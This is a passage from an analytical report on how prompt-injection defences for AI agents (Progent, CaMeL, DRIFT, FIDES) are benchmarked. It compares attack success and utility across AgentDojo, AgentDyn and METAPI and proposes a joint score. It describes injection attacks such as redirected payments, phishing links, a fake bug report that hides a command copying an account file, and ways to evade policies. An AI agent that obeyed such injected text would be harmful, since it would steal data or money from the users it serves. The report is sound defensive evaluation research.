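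With GPT-4o-mini, Progent's attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed when AutoDojo replaced the static attack. With Gemini it more than doubled, but only from about six successful attacks to 14. DRIFT's ASR at least doubled with every model, and Ma and colleagues attribute this to the model that judges instructions while the agent runs. CaMeL and ROPE restrict where the arguments of a sensitive call may come from, and rewording the attack didn't help much against either. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE's ASR was 6.4% under the static attack and 4.4% under AutoDojo. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so its figures come from its own designers.

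All of the successful attacks on CaMeL were in the Travel suite. Two hotel-choice goals in that suite, which Shi and colleagues excluded from their 2026 tests, may account for these successes, but the published results don't list successes by goal. CaMeL's low attack-success rates also cover only the benchmark's goals. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels that could leak information, and AutoDojo's attacks didn't target them.

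The table understates what an attacker could do to Progent, for two reasons. First, AutoDojo must produce a new injection and cannot reuse the static one, which is why its ASR is sometimes lower than the static attack's. A real attacker would use whichever works. With GPT-4o-mini, choosing the better of the two attacks for each suite gives 39 successes in 389 cases, or 10.0%, against 7.7% in the table. Second, to save money, the researchers optimised the injections with GPT-OSS-120B writing Progent's policies, then measured success with GPT-4o writing them. The policy writer is the part of Progent that injected text can influence, so the injections were not optimised against the model they had to influence in the test.

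In the static column, attacks on Progent succeeded in 8.2% of cases with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and GPT-4o as the policy writer. In the April 2025 results, which used GPT-4o for both, the rate over the same three suites works out at 3.3%. The 8.2% is close to the 9.4% that Wizwand lists for Progent with GPT-4o-mini, so a weak policy writer is a less likely explanation for the 9.4% than it seemed.

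### How strong is an adaptive attack?

An adaptive attack can be weaker than a fixed one. Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four earlier adaptive attacks, including AgentVigil, and gave each the same number of attempts. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the best of the four succeeded in 23.1% of cases, while the fixed AgentDojo template, which anyone can copy, succeeded in 58.6%. Against Progent, the figures were 5.1% and 8.2%. However, the four attacks had a smaller budget than in their own papers, and two of them did better against nearly every defence when the researchers trained them as originally published.

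A paper that reports a low ASR under an adaptive attack should also report that attack's ASR without the defence and the static attack's ASR with it. If the adaptive attack is weaker than the static one both with and without the defence, its low ASR is not evidence of robustness.

More information doesn't always make an attacker stronger. In a test against PIGuard, Ma and colleagues gave the optimising model the filter's internal scores and the reason for each failure, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent was less likely to follow, the same trade-off that Narisetty and colleagues suspect in their own attack. Doubling the rounds to 12 raised ASR to 30.8%, mostly through gains on Travel. Separate feedback for each user task also raised Travel's rate, from 8.6% to 15.7%.

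### Requests that leave the action open

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. In a fully specified request, such as a change of address with the new address given, the user states the action and all its details. In the middle group he states the action but leaves some details to a document, as when he asks the agent to pay a bill. In the loosest group he doesn't name the action at all. The running Progent example, "do the tasks in this email", belongs in the loosest group. The table gives ASR under AutoDojo with GPT-4o-mini:

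| Request | Cases | No defence | PIGuard | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action left open | 24 | 79.2% | 54.2% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Action stated, details left open | 238 | 60.5% | 31.1% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Fully specified | 127 | 32.3% | 17.3% | 3.1% | 3.9% |

Loosely specified requests are easier to attack when there is no defence or only a filter. An agent that has to get its next task from a document cannot reliably tell the attacker's task from the real one. The attacker can also present his goal as ordinary data, which a filter that looks for instructions will miss.

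Progent and DRIFT don't show this pattern, and Ma and colleagues describe system-level defences as the exception. Their explanation is that for many open-ended requests, these two allow only tools that read data. The policy then blocks an injected payment or message however the attacker words it. This protection depends on keeping the policy narrow, which wasn't possible in the running example.

With GPT-4o-mini, Progent's attack-success rate is about three times as high when the request leaves details open as when it is fully specified, although the reverse is true with Gemini. The paper's statement that every group stays at or below 11% is correct for four of the five models but not for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. With that model, AutoDojo beat Progent in five of the 24 cases that leave the action open (20.8%). The results by suite imply that at least three of those five involved the same Banking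 request, so they are weak evidence of a general weakness, but they do show that an attack can get past Progent when the request is open-ended.

### New tasks and new goals

Progent's ASR rose more when the researchers changed the tasks than when they adapted the attack. Ma and colleagues ran the same static attack on AgentDyn, the newer benchmark with suites for GitHub, shopping and daily life:

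| Agent model | Benchmark | No defence | Progent | Share of attacks that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo (three suites) | 58.6% | 8.2% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AgentDyn | 51.1% | 15.2% | 30% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | AgentDojo (three suites) | 50.4% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | AgentDyn | 52.0% | 7.1% | 14% |

The difference arises because the policies stopped fewer attacks, not because the attacks were stronger, since attack success rates without a defence are similar on both benchmarks. In the daily-life suite with GPT-4o-mini, the static attack succeeded against Progent in 31.0% of cases and AutoDojo in 28.5%. This is close to the test of unfamiliar tasks proposed earlier, and Progent did not match its AgentDojo figures in it. Attack success against ROPE stayed at or below 2.9% on AgentDyn with both models, although ROPE's audited table of sensitive tools covers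 those suites.

All of these attackers adapted their wording, but none could choose a different goal. In AutoDojo, each attacker is given one of the benchmark's goals and has to find text that achieves it. Progent's own tests and Narisetty and colleagues' rerun also keep the benchmark's goals. An attacker who knows the policy would instead look for something harmful that the policy already permits.

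Muruaga's policy let through 3.0% of attacks overall but 30.0% of manipulation attacks in Workspace, where it has a calendar weakness. An attacker who knew about this weakness would target the calendar instead of trying to steal data, which suggests how much knowledge of the defence could matter. The attack would need no rewording, and no solver or approver would be involved because the policy would not have to change. Narisetty and colleagues say their next study will look at an attack that uses only the agent's authorised actions.

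## How utility is measured with and without an attack

A tighter policy would leave that attacker fewer permitted actions to misuse, but it would also block more of what users ask for. An agent that refuses every request has an ASR of 0%, and at least one real defence comes close to this extreme. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar and colleagues added data-theft attacks to τ-bench, a benchmark of conversational tasks, and gave a GPT-4o agent a detector that looks for injections in tool results. The detector cut ASR from 56.1% to 0%, but it also cut benign utility from 51.7% to 6.9%. By ASR alone, it ties with the best defence they tested.

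InjecAgent could not have shown this because it doesn't measure utility. Its prewritten tests leave the agent no user task to finish. The same detector also scored 0% on InjecAgent against the "enhanced" attack.

### Why the two utility measures can disagree

A defence can break a task by blocking a call the task needs. It can also rescue a task by stopping an injection from diverting the agent. Without an attack there is nothing to rescue, so benign utility mostly shows the damage, while utility under attack shows the balance between damage and rescue. These are Bhagwatkar and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o on AgentDojo:

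| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| CaMeL (published result) | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

The tool filter and CaMeL both restrict what the agent can do, and both lower benign utility while raising utility under attack. CaMeL's utility is almost the same with and without an attack, which fits a design in which outside text cannot change the steps the agent takes.

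CaMeL's loss of benign utility is harder to determine. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reprinted the figures CaMeL's designers had published, so the CaMeL and undefended rows come from different setups. The averages are also calculated differently. CaMeL's 53.6% corresponds to 52 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, whereas the undefended 83.0% is an unweighted mean of the four suites. Weighting the suites by their number of tasks lowers the undefended figure to 80.8%, which reduces the loss from about 29 points to about 27.

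In 2026, Shi and colleagues reported a milder version of the same pattern for Progent. Across several agent models, benign utility stayed the same or fell slightly, and utility under attack rose. When Progent refuses a call, its error message repeats the user's original request, which probably contributes to the rise. The claim that Progent improves utility therefore holds only for runs that contain an attack.

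A defence can greatly increase the share of tasks an agent completes under attack. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested Prudentia, an agent they built on FIDES, on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites containing injections. With o3-mini, the undefended agent completed 25.0% of the Reddit tasks and Prudentia completed 58.3%. They explain that injected instructions often confuse the undefended agent, whereas Prudentia hides untrusted text from the planning model. However, the user tasks on these sites suit that approach very well, because they only involve posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never needs to read the hidden text.

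Small changes in benign utility deserve less attention than they usually get. If AgentDojo's 97 user tasks are independent, a benign utility of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about eight points either way. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks on which their sanitizer seemed to lower benign utility, and attributed two to the sanitizer and seven to ordinary agent mistakes. A report of no utility loss on AgentDojo usually rules out a large loss, but not one of a few points.

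### AgentDojo's definition and its task checkers

Debenedetti and colleagues say they count a security case towards utility under attack only if the agent solves the user task "without any adversarial side effects", but their code applies a narrower test. Each user task has its own utility function, which checks the agent's answer and compares the environment before and after the run. A separate function checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. A side effect of the attack therefore lowers utility only if it affects something the utility function checks.

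Published totals show that AgentDojo's code often doesn't enforce the written definition of utility under attack. If it did, no case could count towards both utility under attack and ASR, and the two rates could never add up to more than 100%. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' detailed results for undefended GPT-4o, they add up to 125.7% in Slack (65.1% and 60.6%) and about 116% in Banking (78.2% and 37.7%). In at least a quarter of Slack cases, AgentDojo recorded both that the agent had done the user's task and that the attacker had succeeded.

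A Slack task shows how arbitrary the result can be. The user asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The original utility function requires the colleague's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' repaired version looks for the right content instead. Suppose the colleague is Alice, and an injection tells the agent to send somebody a phishing link:

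| What the agent does | Written definition | Original checker | Repaired checker | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends Alice the summary | Done | Done | Done | Fails |
| Sends Alice the summary in two messages | Done | Not done | Done | Fails |
| Sends Alice the summary and Bob the link | Not done | Done | Done | Succeeds |
| Sends Alice the summary and the link | Not done | Not done | Done | Succeeds |

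In the third row, the agent has sent Bob a phishing link for the attacker, and the original checker still gives it full marks for utility. The agent would lose those marks if it sent the same link to Alice, but only because she would have received one message too many.

The repaired checker is better at determining whether Alice got her summary. But it also gives full credit in the fourth row, where the old counter happened to match the written definition. This is defensible if utility under attack is meant to measure only whether the user's task was done. In that case, papers that use the repaired version should stop describing the result as utility without side effects.

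### Overwritten data and other faults

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a more basic fault in how AgentDojo places some injections. One user task asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called `bill-december-2023.txt`. The injection replaces the items and amounts in the bill, so no agent can complete the task, however well it resists the attack. Cases like this lower the maximum utility an agent can reach under attack and make an undefended agent look more disrupted than it was.

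They repaired both kinds of fault and reran undefended GPT-4o with an attack that tells the agent which tools to call. Utility under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. Slack gained the most, from 65.1% to 84.8%. The published totals don't separate the effect of moving the injections from the effect of relaxing the checkers.

The repairs also change how much a defence appears to help. The sanitizer raised utility under attack by about seven points over the undefended agent on the original benchmark (68.0% against 60.9%), but by only 0.4 points on the repaired one. A claim that a defence makes an attacked agent more useful can therefore depend on which version of AgentDojo was used. The same doubt applies to Progent's published utility figures, which do not come from the repaired version.

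ASB's utility measure has worse problems because it checks only whether the agent called the required tools. An agent that calls every available tool, as Llama 3.3 70B tends to, therefore gets a full score. The order of the calls doesn't affect the score either, even where a real task would require checking a balance before making a payment.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also write that ASB sets utility to zero whenever the agent calls an attacker's tool, but their own results don't fit this. For GPT-4o with a defence that repeats the user's prompt, utility under attack is 67.1% and ASR is 69.1%, so at least 36% of cases must have counted towards both. A reader can't safely interpret ASB's utility under attack without checking which rule the code applies.

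ASB's most important limitation for evaluating a rule-enforcement framework is that its tools take no arguments. Progent kept utility on ASB close to the undefended level, which Shi and colleagues attribute to its model-written policies allowing the tools each task needed. ASB is a fair test of whether the model can pick tools, but it cannot detect a rule that names the right tool and sets the wrong limit on a recipient, a date or an amount. In practice, such rules are the most likely to block a legitimate request.

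### Tasks lost to enforcement

The systems with the strongest guarantees seem to lose the most tasks. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, cite the FIDES and CaMeL papers for a reduction of up to 30% in completed AgentDojo tasks. They argue that the usual comparison exaggerates this loss. FIDES refuses any call that breaks its policy and gets no help from a person, whereas the undefended agent can take any action without asking. Many commercial agents instead ask for approval before every consequential action, such as running code.

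Kolluri and colleagues therefore count how many tasks each agent completes without a single approval. With o3-mini, the figures are:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Same agent, asks only when a call breaks the information-flow policy | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

On this measure, FIDES doubles the number of completed tasks instead of reducing it. The right baseline depends on what a company would do without the defence. FIDES reduces utility if the company would otherwise let the agent act freely, but saves work if employees would otherwise have to approve every email the agent sends. The 24.3% is also somewhat artificial because it assumes a user who never answers a request for approval.

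The Banking trial in *aiAuthZ* (July 2026), described earlier, shows the cost of enforcement when there is almost nothing to gain. Its author, Sai Varun Kodathala, reports these results for the 20 pairs:

| Model | Defence | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Payee list | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0% | 100% | 60% |
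| Gemini 3 Flash | Spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Payee list | 0% | 80% | 40% |

The list of known payees blocked one legitimate payment, which lowered benign utility by 20 points. The trial must therefore have included only five user tasks, too few to estimate how often such a list would block legitimate payments. A business that takes on new suppliers every week would have payments blocked far more often than someone who mostly pays the same landlord and electricity company.

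Kodathala, who made the gateway, says it reduced utility overall in this test. He also reports that it blocked seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. Since the attack never reached its goal even without the defence, it is unclear how many of those calls would have done any harm.

Fable 5's results are also odd because, without the payee list, it completed every task when there was no attack and none when there was one. The model may have stopped work when it noticed the injection, or the injection may have overwritten data the tasks needed. Either way, an attacker who can plant text in a bank file can stop this agent from working, even though the attack counts as a failure every time. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest reading utility under attack as a measure of resistance to this kind of disruption.

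### Approvals, delay and tokens

None of the three benchmark measures includes the user's time. Progent needed approval for 6% of its policy updates, but how often it would interrupt a user also depends on the number of updates per task. If a task caused five updates on average, a user would get a request about once every three or four tasks.

The 6% also leaves out the initial policy. In the manual setting that reduced ASR to 0%, the person is supposed to review that policy and every later widening, so each request requires at least one review. Reading a list of tool rules also takes more effort than approving a single payment.

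Kolluri and colleagues measure approvals more directly, by adding up the requests an agent makes across all the AgentDojo tasks it completes without an attack. With o3-mini, the total averages 48.2 over five runs for the agent that asks before every consequential action and 18.8 for FIDES. These totals exclude failed runs, in most of which the agent kept attempting calls that broke the policy. A real user would have to deal with those requests too, at least until she gave up. Kolluri and colleagues also warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking, so a high count is also a security problem.

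Prudentia reduces the number of approval requests by letting the user vouch for data. If an email contains ten things to do, she can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This would suit the "TODOs for the week" request from the running example. But endorsing an email makes all of it trusted, so a user who overlooks an injection has approved the attacker's instruction along with her own tasks. The experiments assume that a person would notice the injection.

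Delay is easier to measure. In the April 2025 version, Progent increased the average time per task from 4.50 to 13.25 seconds. Most of the extra 8.75 seconds probably came from the model calls that write and revise the policy, because checking a call against a policy takes almost no time. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision for his gateway, which uses no language model.

Shi and colleagues suggest turning updates off where cost matters or where the user's request already contains enough information. This could reduce the number of tasks completed, which a measure of time saved would not show. In the April results, updates raised benign utility in Slack from 61.9% to 90.5%, or from 13 to 19 of the 21 user tasks.

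CaMeL is slower still, according to Bhagwatkar and colleagues. It took 8,417 seconds to run the attack cases in Banking and Slack, while their sanitizer took 3,348. If each run covered all 249 cases once, that is about 34 seconds per case for CaMeL and 13 for the sanitizer. CaMeL also used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, and token counts roughly determine the cost of using a commercial model. In the same comparison, the sanitizer used only half the undefended agent's input tokens, although it adds a model that rereads every tool result. The token counts may therefore not cover every part of each system, which makes them an unreliable basis for a budget.

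### A joint score

ASR and utility under attack are both averages over the same security cases, but publishing them separately hides which cases they share. A joint score avoids this:

Joint score = security cases in which the user task is done and the attack fails ÷ all security cases

This measure is close to AgentDojo's written definition of utility under attack, but it narrows "no adversarial side effects" to "the attacker did not reach his goal". PFI's secure utility rate is similar, though it appears to count user tasks instead of security cases.

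The table below applies the score to the undefended agent and three invented defences, all tested on the ten invented cases from the start. It counts utility under attack as the checkers usually do, ignoring side effects.

| Agent | Task done, attack fails | Task done, attack succeeds | Task not done, attack fails | Task not done, attack succeeds | ASR | Utility under attack | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
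| Undefended | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strict policy | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Loose policy | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10% | 70% | 60% |

The strict policy lowers utility under attack from 60% to 50% but raises the joint score from 40% to 50%. The undefended agent's 60% includes two cases in which it did both the user's task and the attacker's, and hardly any user would call that a success.

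For real systems the joint score usually has to be estimated, since papers publish only the totals. Those totals still limit it:

max(0, utility under attack − ASR) ≤ joint score ≤ min(utility under attack, 100% − ASR)

When ASR is zero, the joint score equals utility under attack. In the aiAuthZ trial, for example, the payee list lowered Gemini 3 Flash's joint score from 60% to 40%, and Fable 5's was 0% throughout. Applying the limits to each suite in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' AgentDojo results for GPT-4o, and then averaging the suites, gives:

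| Benchmark version | Defence | Utility under attack | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 60.9% | at most 50.5% |
| Original | Sanitizer | 68.0% | about 68% |
| Repaired | None | 72.2% | at most 55.3% |
| Repaired | Sanitizer | 72.6% | about 73% |

On the repaired benchmark, the agent with the sanitizer and the undefended agent tie on utility under attack, but the sanitizer leads by at least 17 points on the joint score. In Slack, the undefended agent has higher utility under attack (84.8% against 73.7%) but a lower joint score, which cannot exceed 40.3%.

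The joint score also has a weakness, because it treats an unfinished task and a successful attack as equally bad. In the invented example, the loose policy scores higher, 60% to 50%, although it lets one attack through. Suppose a successful attack does as much harm as c unfinished tasks. Measured in unfinished tasks, the strict policy then does 5 units of harm and the loose one does 3 + c, so the strict policy is better whenever c is greater than 2. For a bank, where an attack can empty an account and an unfinished task means a customer has to try again, c is surely far above 2. For an agent that drafts restaurant suggestions, it might not be.

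It also doesn't cover runs without an attack, which for most users will be nearly all of them. Benign utility therefore still needs its own column, and so does ASR. A paper would help readers most by publishing the four counts in the middle of the invented table for each suite. Readers could then apply the value of c that suits their own agent. This would require no new runs, because AgentDojo already records both results for every case.

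The joint score could also limit approvals. Kolluri and colleagues report the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals. With the same limit, the joint score would count a case only if the agent completes the task, the attack fails and the agent asks for approval no more than k times. Progent's manual setting starts with a review of the policy, so it would score zero at k = 0 if that review counts as an approval.

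## What changes between the benchmark and a real deployment

Even with better scoring, a benchmark only measures how an agent performs with its own requests, tools and attackers. All three are different in a company's deployment. Most of the differences raise the attack success rate or lower utility, but a few do the opposite.

### Requests that leave the next step open

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defence papers and five benchmarks, including AgentDojo, ASB and InjecAgent, and found that the user's request alone mostly determines what the agent has to do in the benchmark tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. A typical task among the other 91 is to pay the bill in a named file. The agent can predict before making any tool call that it will have to read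 the file and send money.

A model that can predict the calls a task needs can write a policy that allows those calls and little else. Such a policy blocks most attacks, which need other calls, without hindering the user's task. The "TODOs for the week" request from the running example is harder because its policy has to widen after the agent has read outside text. AgentDojo contains few such requests, so both ASR and utility look better there than they would if such requests were common.

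AgentDojo's tool results also contain few instructions that the agent should follow. On a real shopping site, the checkout page may tell the agent to log in first. A defence that ignores every instruction in tool results loses almost no task performance on AgentDojo but would get stuck at that checkout.

Wang and colleagues built a small benchmark, AgentPI, around tasks that depend on what the agent reads. They tested Progent on it with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

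| What the agent has to do | What the attacker changes | ASR with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Use a tool the user names | Which tool the agent calls | Near zero |
| Copy a value from a document into a call | The value | Little better than undefended |
| Choose between two actions based on a fact it reads | The fact | Little better than undefended |
| Calculate something, such as a minimum, before acting | The result | Little better than undefended |
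| Follow the instructions in a named document | Adds a command to the document | Near zero |

In the three middle rows, the agent makes a call that the policy has to permit, but with a wrong value or for a wrong reason. Progent also completed fewer than 30% of the tasks when there was no attack. The agent with Progent took 79% of the undefended agent's time, whereas in its designers' own tests Progent nearly tripled the time per task. Wang and colleagues attribute the speed to early refusals, which end a run before the agent has done much.

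Their survey lists Progent, DRIFT and FIDES among the seven of 41 defences that can in principle handle such tasks without human help, so Progent is one of the better candidates. GPT-4o-mini may also have written the policies in this test. If so, a stronger policy writer would probably have done better.

### More steps and more tools

AgentDyn, the benchmark on which Progent's ASR was well above its AgentDojo figure, has longer tasks as well as more open ones. Li and colleagues give these averages per user task:

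| Benchmark | Tools available | Steps | Applications involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ASB | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 19.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| AgentDyn | 33.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

Extra steps give the attacker more tool results to inject into and the policy writer more chances to make a mistake. If each step led to one revision of the policy, and each revision had an independent 1% chance of adding a harmful permission, the risk per task would be about 3% at AgentDojo's average task length and 7% at AgentDyn's.

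More tools make it harder to write an accurate policy. Li and colleagues report a sharp drop in Progent's utility on AgentDyn and attribute this to the larger toolset. DRIFT and CaMeL also lost a lot of utility, because both rely heavily on a plan made at the start. According to Ma and colleagues, the AgentDyn results show that CaMeL had zero ASR and zero utility with every model, with and without an attack, so it would come first in a table that gave only ASR.

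Three of DRIFT's designers worked on AgentDyn and had no obvious reason to make DRIFT look bad, but they did set out to write tasks that would be difficult for existing defences. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent must come across. Real users also make simple requests. If half of a company's requests resembled AgentDojo's and half AgentDyn's, Progent's ASR with Gemini-2.5-Flash would be about 4.3%, the average of the 1.5% and 7.1% measured on the two benchmarks with the same fixed attack.

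The two research teams also disagree somewhat about how open-ended AgentDyn is, though both descriptions can be right. Ma and colleagues class 18 of its 60 requests as fully specified, but even when a user says exactly what to buy, the agent may still have to find out that the site requires a login. The request leaves the action itself open in 20% of AgentDyn's security cases, compared with 6% of those in the three AgentDojo suites that Ma and colleagues used.

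### Attacks built from ordinary agent benchmarks

Researchers wrote both AgentDojo and AgentDyn to test security. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *METAPI*, start instead from benchmarks that other people built to measure what agents can do. (Peiran Wang led both this work and the February survey.) Their software turns an ordinary task into a security case in five steps:

1. An undefended agent does the task with no attack, and the software records every call and result.
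2. A language model marks the calls that changed something the task needed changed, and the reads that supplied information for them. It also works out who wrote each piece of text the agent read.
3. The model picks a piece of text that an outsider controls, sets an attack goal and defines a test for success.
4. A second model writes the injection and revises it for up to 12 rounds, using the agent's reaction each time.
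5. The agent does the whole task again from the start, with the injection in place and a defence switched on.

Whether a harmful change counts as an attack depends on whether its source has the authority to make it. A company sets the amount on its own bills, so a higher amount there is ordinary data. An unrelated email that gets the agent to pay a different amount is an attack, because its sender has no authority over the bill. Similarly, a shop may change its prices, but redirecting the user's delivery would be an attack.

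Of METAPI's 183 attacks, 104 redirect a call that the user's task already requires, for example by changing the recipient of a payment. A policy that only lists permitted tools cannot stop these. The other 79 attacks add a new action. In the original AgentDojo, only 17% of cases allowed the attack to succeed using just the tools needed for the user's task, so METAPI's mix of attacks is much harder for simple rules to stop.

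The attacks cover 107 tasks from three benchmarks. In AppWorld, a personal assistant works across nine consumer apps. VitaBench has a customer-service agent for deliveries, shops and travel, and Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks. Runs without an attack averaged 16 to 18 steps.

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences. Only DRIFT checked calls against rules. CaMeL can enforce a security policy, but they ran it with a default setting that allows every call, so its protection came from planning the task before reading outside text. They did not test Progent. The agent was DeepSeek-v4-Flash except with Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model. Each cell gives ASR, then benign utility:

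| Defence | How it works | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% / 82.5% | 45.9% / 96.0% | 44.4% / 82.2% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request around tool results | 20.8% / 73.6% | 24.7% / 88.8% | 22.2% / 68.9% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as data | 25.0% / 80.4% | 20.0% / 92.6% | 37.8% / 77.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Model trained to resist injections | 2.1% / 22.9% | 11.8% / 13.6% | – |
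| DataSentinel | Detects injections | 41.7% / 77.1% | 43.5% / 92.5% | 28.9% / 73.3% |
| MELON | Reruns each step without the user's request and compares the calls | 35.4% / 65.1% | 25.9% / 88.5% | 26.7% / 66.7% |
| PromptArmor | Detects and deletes injections | 35.4% / 78.0% | 43.5% / 90.5% | 35.6% / 82.2% |
| CaMeL | Plans before reading outside text | 0% / 33.7% | – | 0% / 0% |
| DRIFT | Checks calls against a plan and rules | 22.9% / 70.5% | 18.8% / 83.7% | 8.9% / 68.9% |

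DRIFT's 8.9% represents four successes in 45 attacks. Over all three benchmarks, 31 of 178 attacks succeeded with DRIFT, about 37% as many as the 83 that succeeded without a defence. When Ma and colleagues ran DRIFT on AgentDojo with an earlier version of the same model, ASR was only 1.3% under the static attack and 2.8% under AutoDojo. DRIFT also reduced benign utility by 12 to 13 points on each of METAPI's benchmarks and used 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens.

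Wang and colleagues trace DRIFT's failures partly to values that the user's request doesn't contain. DRIFT writes a checklist of expected arguments before the agent reads anything. If a payment's recipient has to come from a file, the checklist has an empty entry or a placeholder for it, and DRIFT skips that check when the agent makes the call. If a model accepts a call outside the original plan, DRIFT doesn't check any of its arguments.

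However, the ASR for DRIFT may be too high. METAPI counts an attack as successful if the agent requests the attacker's call with the right arguments, even if the call never runs. Shi and colleagues corrected the same fault in one of AgentDojo's Slack tasks. At least one harmful call, to follow an artist on Spotify, did run, but the published totals don't separate calls that ran from calls that were blocked. METAPI records blocked calls, so its designers could publish the corrected rate without rerunning the benchmark.

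The rate may also be too low because the injections used against DRIFT were probably not written to beat DRIFT in particular. The software can describe a defence to the model that writes the injections, but the 183 attacks form a single set with one text per attack.

CaMeL's attack-success rates of zero are very weak evidence that it is secure. CaMeL often took a different path through the task, and only 20 of AppWorld's 48 attacks reached the point where the agent was supposed to read them. None did on Terminal-Bench, where CaMeL also completed no tasks. Even in the 20 AppWorld cases, CaMeL may have read a copy of the tool result that didn't contain the injection.

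Newer models still need a defence in this setting. On AppWorld, attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time against undefended GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3.

### Shells, built-in tools and harms outside the policy

Terminal-Bench's agent has one tool, `bash`, which runs any command the agent writes, so a rule that allows `bash` without conditions allows any command. Progent's rules can require the command to match a text pattern, but good patterns are hard to write. In one METAPI case, the user asks the agent to repair a program that trains a model. The attacker hides a fake bug report in the program's comments, with a command that supposedly reproduces the bug. The command copies a system account file and then starts the training program. A rule that only checked whether the command ran the training program would also allow the copying.

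In METAPI's results, DRIFT stopped the fake bug report and had its lowest ASR on Terminal-Bench, even though one would expect broader tools to raise ASR. DRIFT also uses a model to judge calls outside its plan, so the low rate may not be due to its rules.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, added a shell to AgentDojo for the tests described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). One attack goal was to make the agent download a program from an untrusted address and run it. CAISI's staff frequently achieved this and two other new goals, mass data theft and personalised phishing, against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no rule enforcement. A tool-call policy has to stop the download attack at the first command, because the program can act without making any tool calls once it is running.

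Shi and colleagues place several kinds of harm outside Progent's scope:

- Attacks that use only permitted actions, as when a seller's product page persuades a shopping agent to prefer that product to equally valid ones.
- Attacks on text output, such as a false statement planted in a summary.
- Built-in tools that bypass the proxy. Progent can run as a separate server between the agent and its outside tools, which requires no change to the agent's code. It then cannot check tools inside the agent itself. Developers can cover those by building Progent into the agent.
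- Actions on a graphical interface. Progent cannot yet express a rule about where an agent may click, which rules out many browser agents.

The benchmark doesn't count most of these harms, so they don't change the published ASR. They would still add harmful events in a deployment, and the first two would do so even if the policy worked perfectly.

### The same tasks in other software

Shi and colleagues come closest to a deployment in their tests with LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenHands. They kept AgentDojo's tasks and moved its tools to separate servers. They built Progent into the first two frameworks and used the proxy for OpenHands.

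The integration changed the system prompts, the agent's control loop and the way it retries after an error. A bug in the integration, such as a call that skipped the policy check, could have raised the attack success rate (ASR). But the policy writer received the same requests and tool descriptions as before, so the policies were probably much the same. We would therefore expect an ASR of around 1% if the integration works, and this result doesn't show how Progent handles new requests.

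The OpenHands test was also unlikely to expose the gap in the proxy. AgentDojo's attackers try to get emails sent or money moved, and the tools for that were on the servers Progent was checking. An attack aimed at OpenHands' built-in functions would have tested the gap. Running Progent on programming tasks, which OpenHands is built for, would also have tested it on new requests.

Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a system of seven agents, in which a coordinator passes work to six specialists. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. The specialists were new, but the tasks again came from AgentDojo.

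### Rules that somebody has to maintain

A benchmark policy only has to last for one experiment. In a company, employees add tools, change suppliers and take on new work, so whoever maintains the policy must repeatedly choose between blocking legitimate tool calls and loosening the rules.

Even researchers avoid some of the work of setting up policies. Ma and colleagues did not test CaMeL on AgentDyn because doing so would have required extensive policies for each suite. METAPI's designers had a CaMeL policy for AppWorld but left it switched off. An IT department with other duties is unlikely to set up policies more thoroughly.

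Policies written by a language model take less work to maintain, but users must approve some of the updates. Only 6% of Progent's updates needed approval on AgentDojo, where the agent can plan most tasks from the request alone. On AgentDyn, where every task requires a change of plan, a narrow initial policy would probably have to be widened at least once per task. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve a change they should have rejected, or phrase a request so vaguely that the initial policy is already too broad.

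### A hundred attempts

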